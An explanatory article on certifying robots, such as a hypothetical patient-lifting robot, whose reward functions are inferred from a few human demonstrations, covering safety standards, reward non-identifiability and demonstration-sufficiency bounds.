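# Certifying machines whose objectives are learned from a few demonstrations

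## What is a learned objective, and what does certification check?

A learned objective is a goal that a machine infers from examples of people doing a task, rather than one an engineer wrote down. Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product meets certain requirements. Certifiers check a machine against a specification written before it was built. This is harder when the machine learns its objective from a few demonstrations, because part of the specification is then a statistical estimate whose exact error is unknown.

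The running example here is a hospital robot imagined by Brown and Niekum (2017) in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which learned from demonstrations to lift patients out of bed. Suppose nurses gave the demonstrations by steering the robot's arms through several lifts while it recorded the movements. No hospital routinely uses such a robot, but researchers are developing prototypes. Reuters' *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (2025) describes AIREC, a 150 kg humanoid in a Tokyo laboratory, rolling a man onto his side, as a carer would to change a diaper or prevent bedsores. The AIREC project is also working on the harder task of helping patients sit up.

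### Situations, actions and rewards

A situation (researchers usually say "state") is everything the robot takes into account at a given moment, such as the position of the patient's shoulders and the load on each arm. An action is what the robot does next, such as raising the left arm a centimetre or loosening the grip. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, and in current robots it is usually a neural network. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions the nurse took in them.

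A reward function gives each situation a score. The robot tries to maximise the total return, which is the sum of those scores over the whole lift, averaged over the situations in which a lift might start and the ways it might unfold. Brown and Niekum write the expected total as

V = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

where s₀, s₁ and s₂ are successive situations, R is the reward function, E denotes the average, and γ is a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1 that makes later scores count for less. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features of the situation. Whoever fixes the weights has then fixed the objective.

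A toy calculation, ignoring the discount γ, shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the nurses want lifts to be short, because being lifted is unpleasant, and gentle. Each second of the lift loses one point, and each second in which the grip presses too hard loses three more. A quick lift that takes eight seconds, four of them with too much pressure, scores −8 − 12 = −20. A gentle lift that takes fifteen seconds with no excess pressure scores −15 and wins. If the pressure penalty is one point instead of three, the quick lift scores −8 − 4 = −12 and wins instead, even though the arms, sensors and software are the same.

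Regret measures that kind of mistake as the difference between the best total return possible under the expert's true reward function and the return the robot's policy earns under it. A robot that uses a penalty of one chooses the quick lift. The nurses would score that choice at −20 and the best available option at −15, so the robot's regret is five points.

### Copying the nurses or inferring what they want

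One way to learn from the nurses is to copy them, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), calls behaviour cloning. The developer collects demonstrations, chooses a form for the policy and a measure of the distance between its actions and the expert's, and then adjusts the policy until that distance is small. Nobody states a reward function, and the developer doesn't need a model of how the patient and the bed will respond. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes simplicity as the method's main advantage and counts not needing a model as part of it.

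A robot that copies nurses will sooner or later meet a situation that none of them demonstrated, perhaps because of its own small error, and the recordings won't show what to do next. A close match to the nurses' movements is also weaker evidence of success than it looks, because the arms can follow a nurse's path almost perfectly while a heavier patient slides out of them. In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that completing a task depends on the physical effects of the actions, and that a plausible sequence of actions does not establish those effects.

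Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer a reward function that would explain them, then looks for the policy with the highest expected return under that function. Finding that policy usually requires the robot to try actions and observe the results, which for patient lifting means using a simulator or a dummy. The inferred reward is also not unique. In the toy example, any pressure penalty above 1.75 points makes the gentle lift the better one. But the developer gets an explicit objective that the robot can apply in situations the nurses never demonstrated.

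Gammelli and colleagues use "imitation learning" for both copying demonstrations and inferring an objective from them, while many engineers use the term only for copying. The narrower sense is more useful for certification because copying produces no stated objective to examine.

Copying is also much more common in current robots. Many developers now start with a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. A laboratory has already trained the model on a large body of robot and web data, and the developers fine-tune it on demonstrations of the new task. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) describes behaviour cloning as the usual way to do this fine-tuning. In the paper's simulated tests, the best model succeeded 75% of the time after 25 demonstrations spread over ten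 tasks, or two to three per task. The tasks were an easy set in which only the layout of the objects varied. Four other models given the same number of demonstrations succeeded between 4.5% and 44.8% of the time.

Physical robots tend to need more demonstrations. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) used 20 for each laboratory-arm task, such as putting a marker in a mug. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, had a low-cost arm put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. A pretrained model succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts after 25 demonstrations. A model trained from scratch succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations and 37 of 40 after 100. These measurements were noisy. When Cowling tested the same trained model twice, the results differed by an average of two successes in ten.

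A few dozen demonstrations can teach a robot to do a simple task impressively in a laboratory, but nowhere near well enough for a hospital ward. Robots fall short in industry too. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) rated 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria for factory use, and even the best met only a fraction of them. A language model made most of those ratings and experts checked its judgement, so the individual scores deserve some caution, but the overall shortfall is hard to doubt.

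### Who certifies, and against what

*Conformity assessment*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. The assessment can be done by the maker, through a supplier's declaration, by a buyer, or by an independent third party. StandardsPortal, a reference site on standards, uses the word "certification" only when a third party does the assessment. A NIST slide presentation notes that the third party has no stake in the sale but does have a financial interest in the assessment. Accreditation adds a further check, in which another body attests that the assessor is competent.

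In the European Union, the third party is called a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess certain products before sale when makers are not legally allowed to do it themselves. Much of what the assessor checks comes from standards. A law may require little more than that a machine be safe, and a committee of engineers then writes a standard that turns this into testable requirements. In the EU, a maker who follows a "harmonised" standard can presume that the product meets the legal requirements it covers.

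The assessor needs a specified requirement to judge the product against. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is right for the use. Suppose the specification for the patient-lifting robot requires it to stop within half a second when the load on one arm suddenly drops. An engineer can verify this with a weight and a timer. Validating it requires evidence beyond this test that half a second is soon enough to save a frail patient from a fall, and that a drop in load is the right thing to watch for.

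Machinery engineers distinguish verification from validation slightly differently. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, use "validation" to mean showing that the finished control system meets all its requirements. They count review of the specification as part of verification. A reviewer, preferably from outside the project, checks that the document is complete, correct, understandable and free of contradictions. The timing of the specification matters more than these terms. Hauke and colleagues treat it as the first document in the design process and expressly exclude one that the maker writes after development. An inferred reward function is a product of development, so on their account it comes too late to be a specification.

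### Integrity levels

A safety function is a control action, such as stopping when a person comes too near, whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Engineers set a limit on how often each safety function may fail dangerously. ISO 13849 grades this limit as a performance level (PL), from a to e, and IEC 61508 grades it as a safety integrity level (SIL). The two scales correspond as follows.

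| Performance level | Safety integrity level | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | none | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| PL b | SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 to 3 in a million |
| PL c | SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 3 in a million |
| PL d | SIL 2 | 1 in ten million to 1 in a million |
| PL e | SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in ten million |

SIL 2 and PL d therefore cover the same band of failure rates. Even at the weaker end of that band, a safety function would fail dangerously about once in a million hours, or once in 114 years of continuous operation. Hauke and colleagues use the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1. The current edition dates from 2023, and a matching revision of the part on validation is in draft (ISO, 2026).

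The level a function needs depends on whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way. A patient in a robot's arms is the worst case on all three, so the function would need PL e under this scheme. The target applies to the safety function, such as the emergency stop, and not to the robot's skill at lifting. Cowling's 12 failures in 40 attempts can't be compared with one in ten million per hour, because a ball that misses the basket is not a dangerous failure of a safety function.

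Engineers calculate these numbers from how often parts wear out or break. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a paper-cutting guillotine whose blade must not move unless the operator has both hands on the buttons. From failure data for the buttons, relays, microcontroller and hydraulic valves, they calculate that each of the two control channels would fail dangerously about once in 31 years. After allowing for the second channel and the automatic fault checks, they arrive at 9.7 dangerous failures per hundred million hours, which is PL e. Mistakes in the specification are systematic failures, a different class that an engineer can remove only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating methods or the documentation. Using more reliable parts does not prevent these mistakes, and a control system reduces risk only if somebody defined its safety function correctly at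 the outset.

### A specification that is itself an estimate

Suppose an inspector checks whether the patient-lifting robot's policy earns close to the highest possible return under the inferred reward function. This is feasible, at least in simulation. But if the learning method set the pressure penalty at one point when the nurses' own penalty was three, the robot will choose the quick lift and press too hard for four seconds, and it will still pass the inspection.

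Hand-written objectives can be wrong too. Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, argues that neither writing a reward nor learning one can guarantee that the objective matches what the designer wants. His example is a robot that carries a cup of water to a person and drops it there. This is a fair objection to singling out learned objectives, but a written requirement has an author who can defend it, and reviewers can argue with it line by line. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, similarly contrasts formal specifications, which make requirements available for checking, with learned policies, which offer only weak guarantees about what will happen and why. A learned reward function falls between the two. It is explicit enough to check a policy against, but its weights come from however many lifts the nurses had time to record,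 and a different set of lifts might have produced different weights.

A robot that only copies the nurses is even harder to verify, because it has no reward function to check its behavior against. The inspector can compare its movements with the nurses' in the situations they demonstrated, but has no stated standard for judging its movements in other situations.

Brown and Niekum propose calculating a high-confidence upper bound on the robot's regret before deployment, and having the robot request more demonstrations until the bound is low enough. Their proposal treats the learned objective as an estimate with some error. Verification needs a specification, and this robot's specification is that estimate, so somebody must validate it first.

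## Why do a few demonstrations leave the objective uncertain?

Many different reward functions would lead an expert to act in exactly the same way, so recordings of what the expert did can't single out one of them. A simplified version of patient lifting, with one unknown number, is enough to show the problem. Suppose the nurses score a lift as

score = −(lifting time) − w × (pressure on the patient)

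where w is the weight they give to pressure relative to time. A fast lift takes 1 unit of time and a slow lift takes 3, and going slowly halves the pressure. The developer knows all of this except w, and has recordings only of light patients, whom the nurses always lift fast.

| Patient | Score of a fast lift | Score of a slow lift | Fast is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (pressure 2 when fast) | −1 − 2w | −3 − w | w is below 2 |
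| Heavy (pressure 8 when fast) | −1 − 8w | −3 − 4w | w is below 0.5 |

If the nurses choose well, the recordings show only that w is below 2. Values of 0.1 and 1.9 both fit every recording perfectly, but the robot would lift a heavy patient fast with w at 0.1 and slowly with w at 1.9.

Ten lifts of light patients show only that w is between 0 and 2, and ten thousand more would not narrow that range. If a fast lift puts pressure p on a patient, the better choice switches from fast to slow at w = 4/p. Fast lifts at a pressure of 2 therefore show that fast is also better for lighter patients, but not which speed is better for heavier patients, who are most at risk from a bad lift.

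### Reward functions that fit the same lifts

A large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A trivial example is the function that gives every situation a score of zero. No policy is then better than any other, so the all-zero function is always a possible solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

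Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by the most. This rules out the all-zero answer, but it gives the developer a single reward function without any new evidence for it, and it works badly in the nurses' case. On light patients, the fast lift beats the slow one by 2 − w points. If w can't be negative, that margin is widest when w is zero, so the robot would ignore pressure and lift every heavy patient fast.

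Scaling is another source of ambiguity. If the nurses doubled every score, they would still make the same choices. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1, which also rules out the all-zero function. In the lifting example, setting the weight on time to 1 fixes the scale and still lets w be anything from 0 to 2. The scale matters to an assessor because regret is measured in points. Without a fixed scale, a maker could reduce a regret of 5 to 0.05 by dividing every weight by 100, even though the robot's behavior would not change.

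A less obvious change is potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one can add a certain kind of bonus to any reward function without changing the best policy. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, with zero for situations that end the task. The new reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ by action a is

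R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. Over a whole lift the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each Φ after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both with the same discount, so these terms cancel and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the lift started, which no policy can change.

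Suppose a robot moves a patient from lying down to sitting on the edge of the bed, and then to a chair, where the task ends. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for sitting on the bed and 0 otherwise. Shaping adds 9 points for sitting the patient up and subtracts 10 for the move to the chair. The discount reduces that 10 to 9, so the total change is zero. The ten-point penalty for finishing the task may look alarming in the new reward function, but it doesn't change what the robot does.

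Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that scaling and shaping are the only changes that cannot lead to a worse policy, unless one assumes more about the environment.

### What unlimited recordings would settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what would remain unknown about the reward even with unlimited data. If the expert always acts optimally, the recordings show which actions are best in the situations the expert visits, but they barely constrain the reward in other situations.

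Recordings of light patients help us infer the objective for heavy ones only because the example assumes that one w applies to everybody and that harm is proportional to pressure. Structural assumptions like these are the most common way to handle the ambiguity, and a good one when engineers or clinicians can defend them. But they can be wrong. For example, if a frail patient's skin tears above a certain pressure, no single w describes what the nurses want.

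An expert who makes mistakes can be more informative than a perfect one. A common model, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that experts choose better actions more often, with

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected total return of that action)

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Suppose the nurses fit this model with β = 1. If w is 0.25, the fast lift of a light patient is 1.75 points better than the slow one, and the nurses choose it about 85% of the time. If w is 1.5, the gap is half a point and they choose it about 62% of the time. The developer could then estimate w from light patients alone, by counting the slow lifts.

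But this works only if the developer knows β. With w = 1.5 and β = 3.5, the nurses would also lift fast 85% of the time. A careless nurse who hardly minds pressure and a careful nurse who minds it a lot would leave the same record, but they would want different lifts for a heavy patient.

Even perfect knowledge of a Boltzmann-like expert's behaviour does not settle which reward function the expert has. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a closely related model in which the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. They prove that a developer who knows the expert's whole policy can choose any values for how good each situation is in the long run and still find a reward function that fits. They explain this by counting unknowns. With 1,000 situations and 5 actions, there are 5,000 rewards to find. The policy supplies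 only 4 independent probabilities per situation, because the 5 must add up to one, so 1,000 numbers remain free. An action may be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the policy reflects only the combination.

Much of this uncertainty is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if the expert is Boltzmann-rational, all the reward functions that fit unlimited data rank every policy in the same order. If the expert is always optimal, those reward functions have the same best policy but usually rank the others differently. This is a weakness because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, training often stops short of the best policy.

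These reassuring results apply only when the robot works in the environment where the nurses gave the demonstrations. Suppose that when the nurses raise one arm in a certain way, the patient stays settled nine times in ten and slips once. One reward function gives 0 for staying settled and −10 for slipping, an average of −1. Another gives −2 for staying settled and +8 for slipping, which also averages −1. Nurses with either reward function would behave identically. On a ward where patients slip twice in ten, the first average falls to −2 and the second rises to 0, so the second function rates the movement higher even though it is more dangerous there.

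Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one, this kind of reshuffling can give an action any average reward. They mention robots trained in simulators as an example. The reshuffling is possible only if the reward depends on the outcome of an action, not just on the current situation and the action. A developer could therefore prevent it by choosing a reward that ignores outcomes, or could forbid rewards for slipping. Both protections come from the developer's decisions, not from the recordings.

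### Watching experts in different environments

Demonstrations from different environments can also reduce uncertainty about the objective. Cao and colleagues show that if two experts share a reward function but face sufficiently different environments, or discount the future differently, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any decision. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts in three environments.

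Cao and colleagues find that one environment can be enough to identify the reward if the task has a fixed deadline, the reward doesn't change over time and the developer knows the value of each final outcome. The expert's choices shift as the deadline approaches, which helps to separate immediate from future rewards. The environment must also offer enough variety in the paths the expert could take. All of these theorems assume complete knowledge of the experts' policies. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies can turn into large errors in the reward. Two nearly identical wards would therefore be a poor choice of environments.

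*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the learner choose the environments in which it watches the expert. The paper separates ambiguity that comes only from how the reward is written down, such as its scale, from ambiguity that a better experiment would remove. If the learner could choose any environment, the number it needs would grow only with the logarithm of the number of situations, so doubling the situations would add a fixed number of experiments. The paper also gives a method for learners with a restricted choice of environments, which is the realistic case in a hospital.

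In the lifting example, one well-chosen observation can show what ten thousand routine ones could not. If a nurse who chooses well lifts a heavy patient slowly, w is above 0.5, and the robot should do the same. Asking a nurse which of two lifts was better also helps. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons of this kind, between fragments of behaviour, can in principle determine the reward for everything physically possible. That result depends heavily on the exact pattern of the noise and on unlimited comparisons, but a nurse can compare two lifts of a heavy patient without putting a real patient through the worse one.

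### When the model of the nurses is wrong

The heavy-patient observation resolves the uncertainty about w only if the nurse chose well. If the ward is short of staff, the nurse might lift a heavy patient fast because three others are waiting. The developer would then infer that w is below 0.5, even though the nurse may think that pressure matters a great deal and regret having hurried.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never separate goals from errors. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", the process that turns the reward function into actions, including any biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The nurses could want nothing and lift from habit, want only to make the exact movement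 they are making at each moment, or want to hurt their patients but consistently fail by lifting them gently. If the robot assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule out the silly ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The explanations from habit and from momentary wishes are about as short as any can be. The program describing the malicious-but-incompetent nurse is almost the same length as the one for the ordinary nurse, because it needs only two extra minus signs. They also conjecture that a sensible account of human goals and biases would be longer than the silly ones.

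Regulators don't need to worry that nurses secretly hate their patients, but the reason is something people already believe about nurses, which no number of recorded lifts could establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. They aren't pessimistic about this, since people judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. The maker therefore has to assume something about how the experts choose, and an assessor can ask what that assumption is and whether it is true of these experts.

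Skalse and Abate work out how wrong the assumption about the experts can be before the learned objective goes wrong too. They cover the three most common models, in which the expert is always optimal, is Boltzmann-rational, or also values variety. The always-optimal model tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model still leads to the right best policy if the real experts choose the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. A nurse who occasionally rushes therefore does little harm to the learned objective, but a ward where rushing is the norm breaks the condition. Assuming the wrong β is also harmless, provided the developer knows how the experts behave in every situation that matters. In the lifting example the developer doesn't, because the demonstrations include no heavy patients.

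None of the three models is robust to even a slight error in the discount γ or in the description of how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1. An arbitrarily small error in either can produce a distance of about 0.5, which they regard as very large.

Potential shaping makes the robot's behavior so sensitive to the discount, which is easiest to see when the robot plans with a different discount from the one used in learning. In the bed-to-chair example, nothing limits the size of Φ. If Φ is 1,000 for sitting, the reward function adds 900 points for sitting the patient up and subtracts 1,000 for laying the patient down. With γ at 0.9 the two cancel, because the later penalty is discounted to 900. If the robot plans with γ at 0.89 instead, the penalty is discounted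 to 890 and each round trip earns about ten points. Unless its other scores outweighed this, the robot would do best by sitting the patient up and laying them down indefinitely.

These are worst cases, and they assume unlimited data. A learning method that favours small scores is unlikely to choose 1,000. Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in the observed behaviour can cause large errors, but note that the proof involves reward functions very close to zero, which few experts are likely to have. They cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) in which a wrong model of the expert caused large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrank as the model improved, so better models are useful even though none guarantees a correct result.

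Some errors are easy to predict. The standard models use a constant discount rate, but a large body of psychological research suggests that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. The models also treat the expert as neutral about risk, which nurses handling frail patients surely aren't. A developer can also be mistaken about which options the expert had. If the hoist needed for slow lifts was broken that week, a fast lift provides no information about w.

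### What a test set can't expose

Machine-learning developers usually check a model on a held-out test set, which is a set of examples kept back from training. If they draw it at random from the same recordings, it will contain the same kinds of patient. On 1,000 held-out lifts of light patients, a robot with w = 0.1 and a robot with w = 1.9 would both predict every lift correctly. A perfect score is good evidence that the robot will handle the next light patient as the nurses would, but it is no evidence about the heavy patient, and a larger test set of the same kind would not change that. The same limit applies to testing a robot that merely copies the nurses.

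*Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives an example from driving. In the recordings, a driver always stops for a pedestrian who is crossing the street with dogs. Dogs without people are rare and do not appear in the data. Several reward functions fit these recordings. One ignores dogs, a second rewards stopping for pedestrians with dogs, a third rewards stopping for pedestrians or dogs, and a fourth rewards stopping for anything, including leaves and plastic bags. The driver meant the third. A car that learned the second might drive into a stray dog, and one that learned the fourth would brake for litter, yet all four would pass a test made from the same recordings. In the paper's experiments, adding demonstrations did not guarantee a better reward function. The paper proposes having people check the machine's explanations of its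 reward, which is one of several ways to probe a learned objective directly.

Experts' skill makes the gap worse. A competent nurse keeps the patient from sliding, so the recordings contain few slides or none, and little about how much extra time a nurse would take to prevent one. The recordings therefore provide the least data on the cases that worry a regulator most. Staging hazards with a dummy would supply some of the missing examples, but a dummy doesn't tense up or grab the bed rail, and the results on changed environments give no assurance that a reward inferred from staged demonstrations will suit a person.

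A regulator can still ask for recordings from situations where the remaining candidate reward functions disagree. For the lifting robot, that means recording nurses as they lift heavy patients on a properly staffed ward, then asking them whether they lifted at the speed they thought was right.

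## How many demonstrations are enough?

For small grid-navigation tasks, published answers range from about five demonstrations to more than three million. The answers are lower for methods that assume more about the expert and the objective. So when a maker claims that 25 recorded lifts are enough, an assessor needs to know what the maker is assuming.

### Guarantees that hold for any weights

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to match an expert's performance without learning the expert's reward function. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. A policy's expected return is found by multiplying each feature's average discounted total by its weight and adding the results. If the robot's average totals match the nurses',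 so does its expected return, whatever the weights are. In the lifting example, a robot whose lifts take as long and press as hard as the nurses' on average scores as well as they do for every value of w.

The demonstrations are needed only to estimate the expert's totals. Abbeel and Ng prove that the robot's return will be within ε of the expert's, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

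m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

With four features, a discount γ of 0.95, an error ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to 1,624,056 demonstrations. The number is so large because errors can add up across the four features, and at that discount a feature's total can be 20 times its value at a single moment. To keep the final error within 0.1, the proof requires each feature's average per moment to be correct to within 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof also uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true average for any distribution. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of demonstrations.

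*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2008) treats the problem as a game in which the robot chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the reward function that makes the policy look worst. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's method, which reproduces a mediocre expert's performance, Syed and Schapire's can beat the expert if the developer knows which features are good and which are bad, for example that pressure on the patient is never desirable. The number of demonstrations in their formula grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but the formula also divides the error by three, which multiplies the total by nine. It therefore requires more demonstrations than Abbeel and Ng's formula when there are fewer than nine features. With four features, it requires 3,654,126 demonstrations.

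*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) gives these two figures as the number of demonstrations needed for a normalised regret of 0.1 at 95% confidence in its gridworlds. Normalised regret is the robot's regret as a fraction of the gap between the best policy and a random one. The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, because the figures match what the formulas give for an error of 0.1 raw points. If the best policy beat a random one by five points, a normalised regret of 0.1 would be half a point, and the formulas would give about 65,000 and 146,000 demonstrations, which is still far too many for a hospital.

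In practice, far fewer demonstrations are usually enough. Abbeel and Ng taught a simulated car five driving styles, including hitting as many other cars as possible, from one two-minute drive each. Judging by watching, the learned policies reproduced every style. The formulas give a number that is sufficient even in the worst case, so fewer may be enough. They also use only the features the expert encountered, without the information revealed by the expert's choice of each action.

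*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) notes that in older results the excess error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many. It proves that one measure of the mismatch between the robot's behaviour and the expert's falls in inverse proportion to the number itself, so the same improvement takes only ten times as many. The squared error in the weights also falls at this faster rate, so halving the error itself still takes four times as many demonstrations. The paper also proves that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate when the environment is predictable and the model of the expert is correct. It assumes known features and contains no experiments.

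### Losses under plausible objectives

Brown and Niekum (2017) ask how badly a policy might do under the reward functions that are plausible given the demonstrations, instead of trying to cover every possible reward function. Their method has five steps.

1. Choose a prior, which is a probability for each reward function before seeing any demonstrations. Brown and Niekum use a uniform one, over all weights whose absolute values add up to 1.
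2. Calculate how well each reward function R explains the demonstrations, using the Boltzmann model of the expert:

   P(demonstrations | R) = product over all recorded (s, a) of exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the best expected return available after taking action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all the actions b that the expert could have taken. The number β, which Brown and Niekum call c, measures the expert's reliability. The formula gives a higher likelihood to reward functions under which the expert's actions were better than the alternatives.
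3. Draw a large sample of reward functions in proportion to the prior multiplied by this likelihood. The computer takes a random walk through the possible weights, spending more time where the probability is higher. It must recompute the best policy at each step, which makes the method slow.
4. For each sampled reward function, calculate the policy's loss, meaning its regret if that function were the expert's true one.
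5. Sort the losses from smallest to largest and take a high one as the upper bound.

The bound is on the value at risk, a measure borrowed from finance. The 95% value at risk is the loss that the policy will not exceed with 95% probability. With 1,000 sampled losses, the obvious estimate is the 950th smallest, but a different random sample would have put a slightly different loss in that place. On average, 950 of the 1,000 losses fall below the true value at risk, with a standard deviation of about 6.9. To be 95% confident of not underestimating it, Brown and Niekum move up to position

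0.95 × 1,000 + 1.645 × √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05) − 0.5 = 960.8

which they round up, so the bound is the 961st smallest loss.

The first 95% figure concerns uncertainty about what the expert wants. The second covers only the uncertainty from the computer's random sampling, which a maker can reduce by running the program for longer. With 100,000 samples, the bound would be at about the 95.1th percentile instead of the 96.1th. A certificate that listed "95% confidence" without specifying which figure this was could badly mislead a hospital.

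The lifting example can be worked out by hand. If the developer starts with a uniform prior and assumes that the nurses always choose the better lift, the recordings of light patients leave w, the weight on pressure, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. For a heavy patient, the fast lift then loses 4w − 2 points when w is above 0.5, and the slow lift loses 2 − 4w when w is below 0.5.

| Lift for a heavy patient | Average loss | 95% value at risk | Worst possible loss |
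|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.25 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Slow | 0.25 | 1.6 | 2 |

There is a 5% chance that w is above 1.9, in which case the fast lift loses more than 5.6 points, and a 5% chance that w is below 0.1, in which case the slow lift loses more than 1.6 points. The developer can therefore tell that the slow lift is the safer choice without knowing w. If a loss of 1.6 points is unacceptable, one recording of a nurse choosing the slow lift for a heavy patient would reduce it to zero.

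### Results on grids and a simulated road

Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random nine-by-nine grids. Each square had one of eight kinds of terrain, and the robot had to infer from demonstrations which kinds were good or bad to cross. Brown and Niekum compared their bound with one derived from Syed and Schapire's formula.

| Demonstrations | 95% value-at-risk bound | Older bound |
|---|---|---|
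| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The new bound was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of trials. The older formula would need 23,146 demonstrations to lower its bound to 0.94. With fewer than about 200 demonstrations, its bound is 10 or more, which provides no information because no policy in these grids can lose more than 10 points. The rewards of any two squares differ by at most 1, and the discount of 0.9 limits the total loss to ten times that.

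However, these tests favored the new method. Brown and Niekum drew the true rewards from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior, simulated a perfect expert, and had the method assume a nearly perfect one. The results show that the bound works when its assumptions are true. The older bound holds for any weights, so the difference between the two numbers partly reflects how much each method assumes.

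The second experiment used a simulated three-lane highway where the car drives faster than the other traffic. Brown and Niekum gave the method a single demonstration, 100 time steps long, in which the car changed lanes at random without hitting anything. They then calculated bounds for three ready-made policies and averaged the results over 20 runs.

| Policy | Average collisions | Bound from feature totals | 95% value-at-risk bound |
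|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The value-at-risk bound ranks the policies correctly, which is impressive for one demonstration. The simpler bound, the largest gap between the policy's feature totals and the demonstration's, ranks the safe driver last. The safe driver keeps to the right while the demonstrator used every lane, and that difference outweighs the rarer collisions. But the value-at-risk bound for the car that ignores traffic is only 0.24 points above the safe driver's, so a pass mark of 1.1 would have let through a policy that averages almost 14 collisions. A regulator can't tell from a correct ranking alone where the pass mark should be.

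### Letting the robot decide when to stop

Trinh and colleagues turn the bound into a stopping rule. After each demonstration, the robot updates its sample of reward functions, finds the best policy under the most probable one, and calculates the 95% value-at-risk bound on that policy's normalised regret:

normalised regret = (best return − robot's return) / (best return − return of a random policy)

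A value of 0 means that the robot performs as well as possible, and a value of 1 means that it performs no better than a robot acting at random. If the bound is above a threshold chosen in advance, the robot asks for another demonstration. Otherwise it reports that it has enough demonstrations.

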